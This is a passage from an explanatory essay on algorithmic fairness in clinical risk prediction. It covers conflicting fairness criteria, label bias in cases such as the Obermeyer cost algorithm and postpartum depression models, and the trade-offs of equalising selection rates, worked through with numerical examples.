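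The best-known results on conflicting fairness criteria concern error rates, predictive values and calibration rather than selection rates. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, but the COMPAS case revived the subject.

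Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. She used data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Her explanation rests on an equation that follows from the two-by-two table:

false positive rate = prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × sensitivity

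If two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. With a predictive value of 28% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 16% in A and 30% in B. Chouldechova defines selection-rate parity, which she calls statistical parity, but sets it aside. She considers it suited to employment and admissions but "a difficult criterion to motivate" when predicting reoffending.

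Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions on risk scores, without applying a threshold. The scores must be calibrated in each group, and the two groups must have the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average score among people without it. The running example meets only the first condition. Among patients with the disease, the average predicted risk is 19% in A and 26% in B. Among those without it, the averages are 6% and 11%.

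A short calculation shows why all three conditions can seldom hold. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its prevalence p. If S₁ is the average score of people with the outcome and S₀ that of people without it, then

p = p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀

which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) = S₀ ÷ (1 − S₁)

If S₀ and S₁ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same too, and so is prevalence. The only exception is a perfect model, where S₀ is 0, S₁ is 1 and the division is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish their conditions from selection-rate parity, which they describe as often neither feasible nor desirable in the kinds of risk assessment they discuss.

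A perfect model satisfies every condition in these two papers, since it makes no errors, is calibrated and has a predictive value of 100% in every group. It still fails selection-rate parity in the running example, with a ratio of 0.56. Better prediction can therefore reduce the COMPAS conflict, but it does not close a selection-rate gap caused by differences in prevalence.

These results also apply to people's decisions, because a doctor's scan orders have a sensitivity, a false positive rate and a selection rate, connected by the same equations. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that fairness should be judged by the doctor's final decision, because a doctor can correct a biased prediction or add a bias of their own. That is a good reason to measure who gets a scan.

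### How much a tolerance helps

The proofs above mostly concern exact equality, which no hospital would expect. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups in the false positive rate, the share of cases missed and the predictive value. In their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that met all three conditions, even with a moderate gap in prevalence. Such models were often easier to find when only a small number of people could be selected.

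Their result does not carry over to selection rates. Suppose a model finds 60% of the cases in both groups, with false positive rates of 5% in A and 8% in B and predictive values of 48% and 52%. All three measures differ by at most 5 points between the groups, so the model would pass the kind of test Bell and colleagues propose. But it flags 9.0% of A and 14.7% of B, a ratio of 0.61, far below four-fifths.

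The effect of a tolerance for unequal selection rates depends on whether it applies to their difference or their ratio. Under error-rate balance, the selection rates of A and B can differ by at most 5.6 points, so a tolerance of 6 points would remove the conflict. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would not, because an accurate model's ratio is close to the perfect model's 0.56.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, express the conflict as a minimum number of errors. If a hospital flags more patients in a group than have the disease, the surplus must be false positives, and if it flags fewer, the shortfall must be missed cases. The share of wrong decisions in a group is therefore at least the distance between its selection rate and its prevalence. Two groups with equal selection rates cannot both be at distance zero, so

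A's error share + B's error share ≥ gap in prevalence − gap in selection rates

With exact parity, the two groups' error shares in the example must add up to at least 5.6 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error share of 2.8% or more. Each percentage point of difference in selection rates that the hospital tolerates lowers the minimum total by one point.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so a hospital could keep its overall error rate low by concentrating errors in the smaller group.

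In an experiment on census data, Zhao and Gordon trained a model to predict high income, which 31% of men and 11% of women had. Reducing the selection-rate gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points raised the sum of the two groups' error rates from 27.5% to 29.5%. Stronger pressure towards parity reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36%. Approximate parity therefore added much less error than the last step towards exact parity.

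The bound matters little in medicine, where thresholds are low and most models make far more errors than the minimum. At the 10% threshold, the model in the running example is wrong about 14% of A's patients and 28% of B's, a total of 42 points. Scanning nobody would produce perfect parity and only 20 points of error, from missing the 7.2% of A's patients and 12.8% of B's who have the disease. This looks better only because the bound counts an unnecessary scan and a missed case as equally bad. The 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad. With that weighting, the model's errors do as much harm as 4,188 unnecessary scans would, and scanning nobody does as much as 7,488 would.

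### An audit of heart disease models

Transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis is a buildup of misfolded protein in the heart muscle. Doctors often miss it for years, and in the United States it disproportionately affects Black communities. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested four models for detecting it in 3,368 patients with heart failure, 176 of whom had the disease. They dropped one model, which did no better than chance, and audited the other three for differences by race and ethnicity. The Mayo score uses age, sex, blood pressure history and heart measurements, while EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo Amyloidosis analyze ultrasound videos of the heart.

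Prevalence was 20% among Black patients and 4% among white patients. The ratios in the table divide Black patients' figure by white patients'.

| | Mayo score | EchoNet-LVH | EchoGo Amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Black patients | 68% | 54% | 88% |
| Sensitivity, white patients | 64% | 56% | 83% |
| False positive rate, Black patients | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| False positive rate, white patients | 14% | 1% | 8% |
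| Selection-rate ratio | 1.55 | 3.85 | 2.91 |
| Predictive value ratio | 3.44 | 1.26 | 1.85 |

EchoNet-LVH found nearly the same share of cases in Black and white patients but flagged Black patients almost four times as often. Most of this difference comes from prevalence. With white patients' error rates in both groups, the model would have flagged 12.0% of Black and 3.2% of white patients, a ratio of 3.75. A perfect model would have flagged Black patients about five times as often.

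The Mayo score comes closest to equal error rates, with the same false positive rate in Black and white patients and a 4-point difference in sensitivity. It also has the smallest gap in selection rates, because it flags many patients without the disease in both groups, which reduces the effect of the difference in prevalence. But its positive predictive values are far apart. More than half of the Black patients it flagged had the disease, compared with about 15% of the white patients. EchoGo Amyloidosis found the most cases in both groups, but a Black patient without the disease was more than twice as likely as a white one to be flagged.

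Hourmozdi and colleagues used the Aequitas software with its default tolerance, which they describe as the "80% rule". They marked a ratio of 0.64, for Hispanic patients under EchoNet-LVH, as a disparity but left the ratio of 3.85 unmarked. Both would count as unfair under Aequitas's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.25. The other marks in their table suggest a one-sided rule that marks a group only if the model flags it less often, has a lower predictive value in it or misses more of its cases.

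A one-sided rule makes some sense here, because a flag leads to further tests for a disease that doctors underdiagnose. But the mark for Hispanic patients is misleading. Prevalence was 4% among both Hispanic and white patients, and the model found a slightly larger share of the Hispanic patients' cases (60% against 56%). It flagged Hispanic patients less often because it raised almost no false alarms among them. Fewer than ten Hispanic patients had the disease, and flagging one more Hispanic patient would have raised the ratio above 0.8.

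The researchers gave most weight to missed cases because Black patients already suffer more from late diagnosis. They found that all three models met their criterion for missed cases among Black patients, and concluded that the risk of harm from racial bias was low. That conclusion is reasonable for missed cases, although EchoNet-LVH missed nearly half of all cases in both groups. It applies less to EchoGo Amyloidosis's extra false alarms among Black patients, who would have to go through the follow-up tests.

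The study design also affected the selection-rate ratios. Hourmozdi and colleagues chose about 19 patients without the disease for each patient with it, to imitate a prevalence of 5%. If they had chosen twice as many patients without the disease, with the same mix of groups, the Mayo score's ratio would have been about 1.3 instead of 1.55, while its sensitivity and false positive rate would have stayed the same.

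## When equal selection rates are a reasonable demand

Sensitivity, predictive value and calibration all compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. If a hospital's records miss more illness in one group than in another, a model can pass those tests and still leave that group without care it needs. Researchers call this flaw in the records label bias, because "label" is the machine learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict. The main argument for selection-rate parity is that it doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, so it can reveal a problem that the other tests miss.

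Paulus and Kent describe how label bias can reinforce itself. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder there. A model that learned from those diagnoses would direct more screening to the same communities, which would produce more diagnoses. A model trained on deaths in intensive care could assign high risks to the kinds of patients who go to hospitals with less aggressive treatment. Doctors who trusted the model might withdraw care from these patients earlier, and more of the patients would die.

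### If half of one group's cases go unrecorded

In the 10,000-patient example, suppose that half of group A's cases never enter the records, perhaps because many patients in A cannot get to the clinic that confirms the diagnosis. The records for group B are complete. The model learned from these records, so the risks it predicts for A are half the true risks. Patients in A with predicted risks of 2%, 8%, 20% and 40% have true risks of 4%, 16%, 40% and 80%.

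| | A, from the records | A, in reality | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 7.2% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Patients with a risk of 10% or more | 15% | 40% | 35% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 26.7% | 53.3% | 28.6% |
| Sensitivity | 55.6% | 55.6% | 78.1% |

Under the hospital's rule, 3,200 of A's patients should get a scan, but the model flags only 1,200. It predicts an 8% risk for the other 2,000, but their actual risk is 16%.

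If the records contain a share r of a group's cases, spread evenly over the risk levels, then

real risk = predicted risk ÷ r

With r at 0.5, a 10% threshold on predicted risk is a 20% threshold on real risk for patients in A. The hospital appears to use one threshold for everyone, but patients in A have to be at twice the risk to get a scan. A smaller gap in the records would still exclude some of these patients. If only a fifth of A's cases were missing, a patient with a real risk of 10%, just enough to warrant a scan, would have a predicted risk of 8% and not get one.

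The model still passes a calibration test in both groups, because the test uses the same incomplete records. The predictive values look almost equal, although more than half of A's flagged patients are really ill. Sensitivity does differ between the groups, but an auditor would probably attribute that to A's apparently lower risk. The sensitivity of 55.6% is also correct only if the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. If all 576 missing cases were among unflagged patients, the model would have flagged 320 of 1,152 cases, or 28%.

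Suppose the hospital bought a model that predicted the records perfectly. It would flag 576 patients in A and 256 in B, and would pass every test that uses recorded outcomes. But it would miss half of the people in A who have the disease. Among the tests covered so far, only the comparison of selection rates, with a ratio of 0.56, would indicate a problem.

With complete records, the hospital would scan 40% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.88. Equal rates would therefore be much closer to the right decisions than the model's rates of 15% for group A and 35% for group B.

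### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems have used commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of these algorithms at an academic hospital, using its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

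The algorithm used insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next. The hospital took high predicted costs as a sign of high need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average medical costs of $35,541 the next year and white patients $34,059.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues look to other causes, such as trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own prejudices. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

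To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ranking by illness alone would probably give a lower share, because the simulation never brought in sicker white patients from below the threshold.

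Selection rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the data and 17.7% of those who qualified, so the algorithm flagged about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. A parity test would have identified white patients as the under-selected group, with a ratio of 0.63, and equalising the rates would have cut the Black share of places to 11.9%. A rough comparison with need would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients had 1.6 times as many chronic illnesses on average (1.90 against 1.20) and were selected at 1.6 times the rate. But the gap in need was apparently wider among the very sick patients the programme was for.

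The algorithm selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients, but later accounts can obscure this. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, a guide for clinicians, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) write that the algorithm identified fewer Black patients as needing additional care, which is true relative to those patients' need.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that their test data had the same racial mix as the whole sample.

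| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Black patients' selection rate ÷ white patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 2.0 |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 2.7 |

The model that predicts total cost comes closest to parity and is the only one to pass with limits of 0.8 and 1.25, but it gives the fewest places to Black patients, who are sicker. Predicting illness instead reduced accuracy on cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the cost model, but for 14.8% of chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%.

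This case weakens the argument for parity as a remedy for unreliable outcomes. Matos and colleagues suggest using a metric that ignores outcomes when the recorded outcome is a measure like health-care spending, but such a metric would have pointed the wrong way here. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by testing calibration against better outcomes, namely chronic illnesses and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

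Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. Changing the outcome that the model predicted reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

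### Two ways of recording postpartum depression

Two studies of postpartum depression show how the choice of outcome can reverse a selection-rate gap. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models of Postpartum Depression* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used insurance records of 573,634 women on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to predict whether a woman would be diagnosed with the condition. After adjustment for other risk factors, white women had about twice the odds of a recorded diagnosis that Black women had (odds ratio 2.06). Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

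One of their models had a selection-rate ratio of 0.31. The abstract does not state which group had the lower rate, but it was evidently Black women, because a later study, *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024), describes these models as predicting higher risk for white women. The model's sensitivity was also 19 points lower for Black women.

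Black women are unlikely to have less depression than white women. Wong and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of low-income and ethnic minority mothers had depression, compared with about 13% of mothers in rich countries generally. They also cite evidence that white women are more likely than Black and Latina women to start mental health care after giving birth, attend follow-up appointments and refill prescriptions. Baxter reports in *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare* that Black women were in worse health than white women whom the models placed at similarly high risk, the same pattern that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

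Wong and colleagues therefore chose an outcome that depends less on access to care. A Los Angeles hospital screens all patients for depression after a live birth, and the models predicted whether a patient's answers to a standard questionnaire would indicate a moderate or high risk. The data covered 19,430 patients, 56% of them non-Hispanic white. The models flagged racial and ethnic minority patients 23.8 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white patients.

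| | Park and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Diagnosis in insurance records | Positive questionnaire result |
| Group with more recorded cases | White women | Minority patients |
| Selection rates | Black women's rate 0.31 times white women's | Minority patients' rate 23.8 points higher |
| Cases found | Sensitivity 19 points lower for Black women | Sensitivity 18.4 points higher for minority patients |
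| Selection rates after reweighing | Ratio of 0.79 | Gap of 2.2 points |

The gap of 23.8 points is much wider than the actual gap in questionnaire results. Minority patients had higher odds of a positive result, with an odds ratio of 1.47 on one questionnaire and 1.38 on the other. For any odds ratio θ, the two groups' rates can differ by at most

(√θ − 1) ÷ (√θ + 1)

which gives 9.6 points for the first questionnaire and 8.0 for the second, however common a positive result is. The models therefore exaggerated the difference at least twofold. They were also not very good at telling the patients apart. Given one patient with a positive result and one with a negative result, they ranked the first higher only 60% to 64% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Predictions from such weak models tend to lie close together, so a small difference in typical risk between groups can put many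 more of one group's patients above the threshold.

Minority patients probably had more false alarms too. The gap in the share of patients flagged was 18.4 points among those with a positive result and 23.8 points overall, which suggests an even wider gap among those with a negative result. Wong and colleagues judged their models by missed cases because underdiagnosis is the known harm in this field. Grote and Keeling defend algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups in this way, provided that the final clinical decisions are fair. But false alarms can use up follow-up services, which Wong and colleagues describe as potentially scarce.

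Both teams then tried reweighing, which gives some patients more influence on the model during training. It brought the selection rates closer together in both studies, but its likely effects on patients were opposite. In the insurance data, it raised Black women's selection rate relative to white women's and made up for some of the missing diagnoses. It also almost eliminated the sensitivity gap, although sensitivity there covers only women with a recorded diagnosis, not those whom doctors missed. Removing race from that model worked less well, leaving a ratio of 0.61.

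In the questionnaire data, reweighing removed most of the extra flags for minority patients, even though they were more likely to have a positive result. It also raised their share of missed cases from 18.4 points below white patients' to 1.8 points above. Wong and colleagues warn that the correction may bring back a bias against these patients. Judged only by the final selection rates, both corrections would seem to have succeeded.

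### What people assume about the data

People who agree on the numbers can disagree about parity because they trust the records to different degrees. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish between the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, the measurements available and the decision itself. In the care management case, these are a patient's need for help, the patient's past costs and whether the patient gets a place in the programme. Nobody can observe need directly, so judging fairness requires an assumption about how well the measurements reflect it.

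One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate. A fair model then treats patients with similar records similarly, and a gap between groups reflects a difference in need. The opposite assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same needs, so any large difference in the records comes from how people collected them. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this second assumption, giving groups equal outcomes guarantees non-discrimination, which they define as decisions not separating the groups more than their real qualities do.

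The proof does not cover groups that actually differ. If the records exaggerate a true difference, equal selection rates remove the true difference along with the exaggeration. Friedler and colleagues consider this discriminatory against the group with the stronger claim, whose members would receive worse decisions than people with weaker claims in the other group.

It makes sense to choose the assumption for each disease, not for a whole hospital. Doctors probably diagnose nearly every broken hip, so differences between groups in those records are likely to be real. But Wong and colleagues report that nearly half of mood and anxiety disorders around childbirth go unidentified, so the records for these conditions are much less reliable.

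### Injustice before the patient reaches the hospital

Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups differ but a decision-maker should ignore the differences because they arose from circumstances outside people's control. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that this is a separate moral claim. They distinguish measurement bias, which makes groups look more different than they are, from "life's bias", the circumstances that turn equal potential at birth into unequal abilities or health. For example, under-recorded depression is a case of measurement bias, while illness caused by poor housing results from life's bias.

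Hertweck and colleagues use two invented cases to reject a rule that seems to follow from these ideas. Under the rule, selection rates should be equal if and only if the groups have the same potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust circumstances have produced a difference between them.

In the first example, a painful and life-shortening disorder is equally likely in every group at conception. Discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near chemical factories, and the pollution makes the disorder more common in their children. A treatment during pregnancy prevents it but causes a migraine about once a month for life. A perfectly accurate test selects pregnancies at a higher rate in the group exposed to pollution, and the cause of the difference is plainly unjust.

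Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to complain. Everyone who would develop the disorder gets the treatment, and everyone else avoids the migraines. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to treat someone who doesn't need it or refuse someone who does.

The second case concerns drones that rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. Each drone saves more people in the city, so a model that maximises lives saved gives city residents perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. There is no measurement error, and the groups live apart because of a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for more equal rates, since everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. They accept that a good policy would compromise between equal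 rates and the number of lives saved.

The first case is more convincing, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, but it depends on a perfect test. Real tests have errors, which may affect one group more than another. The second case has parallels in medicine. For example, a home-visit programme can reach more patients per nurse in a city than in the countryside, so a model that maximises visits would neglect rural patients who are just as ill. If two groups have the same need and differ only in the resources needed to help them, equal rates are a reasonable starting point.

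The first case also shows why an argument for parity in hiring may not transfer to medicine. Unjust circumstances tend to leave job applicants less qualified, so choosing the best qualified adds to their disadvantage. Such circumstances also tend to make patients sicker, but choosing the sickest gives these patients more care, some of which they would lose under equal selection rates. Hertweck and colleagues similarly argue that when a genetic disease is more common in one population, spending more on detecting and treating it there can be fair because it reduces an inequality that nobody chose.

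The hiring argument applies better when a model favours patients who are likely to do well. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimated whether a woman who had had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally the next time. It used race and ethnicity and gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, which steered a disproportionate number of them towards another caesarean. The lower success rates probably reflected income, education and insurance. Label bias is unlikely to explain them, because hospitals seldom misrecord how a baby was born. The objection is that the calculator made past disadvantage a reason for different care. The developers removed race from it in 2021.

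### Scarce places and shared interests

Paulus and Kent think fairness between groups is an issue only when people have competing claims, for example to a donor organ or a bed in intensive care. When a patient is deciding whether to take a statin, the patient and the doctor both want the most accurate prediction, and nobody else loses if the patient takes it. Equalising selection rates here would give some patients the wrong advice without helping anyone. The two cases from Hertweck and colleagues fit this distinction. The prenatal treatment harms people who don't need it, and there is enough for everyone who does, whereas the drones are scarce and everyone wants one.

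Equal selection rates can be a reasonable demand for one use of a prediction but not for another. Doctors use estimates of kidney function both to rank patients for a transplant and to choose the dose of a drug. A patient may have an interest in getting a particular estimate for the transplant ranking, but only in getting a correct one for the dose. A hospital would therefore have to consider selection rates separately for each use of the equation.

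Even for scarce resources, Paulus and Kent call a violation of parity the "least rigorous" notion of unfairness, because large gaps can arise with or without biased decisions. They relate the disagreement to two goals in American discrimination law, protecting individuals from biased choices and reducing inequality between groups. Equal selection rates serve the second goal directly but the first only indirectly, if at all. People who want to reduce inequality still have to decide how large a gap a fair society should tolerate, and Paulus and Kent see no consensus on that.

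Their distinction limits when parity can be required, but selection rates are still a useful warning in both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent point out that label bias can affect any prediction. In the 10,000-patient example, the hospital has enough scans and everyone wants an accurate risk estimate, yet 2,000 patients in A miss a scan because of incomplete records.

### Telling biased records from real differences

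The selection-rate ratio of 0.56 has appeared in two situations. When the records were complete, a perfect model produced it because group B really had more disease. When half of A's cases were missing from the records, a model that matched the records perfectly produced the same ratio, although A had more disease. Nobody can tell these situations apart from the flags and records alone. Paulus and Kent likewise conclude that recognising label bias takes outside knowledge of how people collected the data.

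A hospital can at least work out how many cases would have to be missing from its records for the two groups to have equal need. Recorded prevalence is 7.2% in A and 12.8% in B, so 44% of A's cases would have to be unrecorded if all of B's were recorded. Staff who know the clinics can judge whether that is believable. In the insurance data that Park and colleagues used, the odds ratio was 2.06, so if depression were equally common in both groups, Black women's cases would have to be recorded about half as often as white women's. That is plausible, given how often clinicians miss depression.

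Outside evidence is better than a guess, but it can have a milder form of the same fault. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses, which led researchers to recommend lower cut-offs. The true gap in depression may therefore be wider than the gap in questionnaire results. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from medical records. Black patients in their data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so doctors may have missed some of the Black patients' illnesses.

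Good outside evidence also weakens the case for requiring equal rates, because a hospital that has it can often train the model on a better outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend this, and argue that fixing label bias requires only better data, not a new statistical technique. Equal rates make most sense when no better outcome is available and there is reason to think the groups have similar needs.

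If the evidence suggests that one group has greater need, equal selection rates are too weak a demand for that group. In the insurance data, reweighing brought Black women's selection rate to 0.79 times white women's, just below the four-fifths mark. If depression is at least as common among Black women, as most of the research suggests, a ratio of 0.8 or even 1 would leave too many of them without help.

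## What happens when selection rates are made equal

A hospital that wants equal selection rates can change the data a model learns from, the way it learns, or the threshold that turns its predictions into decisions. Of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, ten changed the data, nine changed the training and eight corrected the predictions after training. Twenty-one changed the model's design, some by removing a protected trait and others by adding one. Several studies did more than one of these. Every study that changed the data or the training reported success, but the reviewers suspect that disappointing results are less likely to be published.

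### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing gives some patients more influence than others while the model learns. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described the method in 2012, and Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, explain how to apply it to a clinical model. Each patient gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Each patient's weight is how common their combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the 10,000-patient example, 80% of patients belong to A and 8.32% of all patients have the disease. If disease were unrelated to group, ill patients in A would make up 6.66% of all patients. They actually make up 5.76%, so each gets a weight of 6.66/5.76, or 1.16.

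| | Has the disease | Does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Group B | 0.65 | 1.05 |

With these weights, both groups have a prevalence of 8.32%. The developers then train the model as usual, but multiply each patient's prediction error by that patient's weight.

Equal prevalence in the weighted data does not guarantee equal selection rates. If the new model used the patient's group as an input and fit the weighted data perfectly, it would predict about 9% for A's patients whose real risk is 8%, and 13% for B's patients whose real risk is 20%. At the 10% threshold, it would flag the same patients as before, but its predictions would be less accurate. At a 15% threshold, it would flag 15% of each group, because it would miss the 400 patients in B whose real risk is 20%.

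### A penalty during training

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its errors on past patients are as small as possible. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, added a second term:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developers choose λ. At zero, training is ordinary, and as λ rises, the model gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap.

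Developers can push a model towards selection-rate parity by penalising the squared difference between each group's mean predicted risk and the overall mean, summed over the groups. In the running example, the squared difference is 1.3 square points for A and 20.1 for B. A's figure is small because A has most of the patients, so the overall mean is close to A's own. Another version of the penalty compares the whole distribution of predicted risks in each group with the distribution for everyone. Both versions act on the predicted risks, so developers don't need to know which threshold a hospital will use.

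A related method, adversarial training, adds a second model trained to predict each patient's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Matos and colleagues describe its use on the records of more than 250,000 patients to try to equalise error rates. Among people who had a heart attack or stroke, the distance between men's and women's predicted risks fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059. The method had almost no effect on the differences by race.

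### Different thresholds for different groups

The simplest method keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a 2026 study of treatment for opioid addiction, describes software that searches for the thresholds that produce the fewest classification errors while keeping the gap between groups within a tolerance. If no threshold produces the required rate exactly, the software switches between two thresholds at random. The study used it to equalise error rates, but the same search works for selection rates.

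In the running example, scanning 19% of each group would require such a lottery. A's threshold would fall to 8%, but only 320 of the 2,000 patients with that risk would get a scan. B's threshold would rise to 20%, and only 80 of the 400 patients with that risk would get one. A patient with a 20% risk would therefore be certain to get a scan in A but have a one-in-five chance in B.

### Three routes to parity

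The hospital could reach parity by keeping its 1,900 scans and sharing them out at 19% of each group, by cutting B's rate to A's 15%, or by raising A's rate to B's 35%. To compare the results, researchers use net benefit, which counts the cases a model finds and subtracts something for each false alarm:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ patients

Here t is the threshold. At 10%, t ÷ (1 − t) is one-ninth, so nine unnecessary scans offset one case found. For A at the start, this gives (320 − 880 ÷ 9) ÷ 8,000, or 2.78 per 100 patients. Scanning by this rule is worth as much to A as finding 2.78 cases per 100 patients with no unnecessary scans.

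| | Scans, A | Scans, B | Cases found | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Net benefit, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 10% | 1,200 | 700 | 520 | 2.78 | 7.22 | 3.67 |
| 19% of each group | 1,520 | 380 | 482 | 2.69 | 5.44 | 3.24 |
| Cut B to 15% | 1,200 | 300 | 440 | 2.78 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Raise A to 35% | 2,800 | 700 | 648 | 2.33 | 7.22 | 3.31 |

Sharing out the 1,900 scans equally moves 320 of them from patients in B with a 20% risk to patients in A with an 8% risk. The hospital finds 64 fewer cases in B and about 26 more in A. Both groups are worse off. A is worse off despite getting more scans because, at a risk of 8%, a scan is expected to do more harm than good.

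Cutting B's selection rate drops 400 patients at 20% risk, which misses 80 cases and spares 320 people an unnecessary scan. When one missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary scans, the spared scans make up for fewer than half of the missed cases.

Raising A's rate adds 1,600 scans of patients at 8% risk and finds 128 more cases, the most of any option. But it takes 12.5 of these scans to find one case, and a 10% threshold means the hospital accepts at most ten. If the hospital lowered its threshold to accept 12.5 scans per case, it would have no reason to refuse the 500 patients in B who also have an 8% risk. Scanning them would make the rates unequal again, at 40% in A and 60% in B.

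Every way of equalizing selection rates reduces the expected net benefit, because a scan is expected to do more good than harm for patients above the threshold and more harm than good for patients below it, whatever their group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, conclude that if a model is calibrated in every group, and the harms and benefits are the same for everyone, a single threshold is best for each group as well as for all groups together.

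### If the records are wrong

The figures in the table assume that the records are correct and the model is calibrated. If half of A's cases are missing from the records, as in the earlier example, the 1,600 patients added by raising A's rate to 35% have a real risk of 16%. Scanning them finds 256 more cases and raises A's net benefit from 7.2 to 8.6 per 100 patients, while B's stays the same.

The other two ways of equalizing the rates don't have the same benefit. Cutting B's rate still means finding 80 fewer cases in B and no more in A. Sharing the 1,900 scans equally now moves some from patients with a 20% risk to patients with a 16% risk, so the hospital finds about 13 fewer cases in total. When the records understate one group's illness, the benefit comes from extra scans, which a hospital with a fixed number of scans can't supply.

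### The levelling-down objection

Cutting B's rate to 15% makes the groups equal without improving anyone's care. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this levelling down. They object that most mathematical definitions of fairness require only that groups be equal, so a method can satisfy these definitions by treating the better-served group worse. Selection-rate parity is an extreme case, because a hospital that scans nobody passes the test.

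The usual reply is that a hospital can commit to reaching parity by raising the lower rate and never cutting the higher one. Whether this helps depends on what the extra patients receive. If the model is used to allocate places in a care programme, patients who were just below the threshold benefit from a place, and the cost falls on the budget. If it is used to select patients for scans, the extra patients benefit only if their risk is high enough. In the running example, this is true if the records are wrong but not if they are right.

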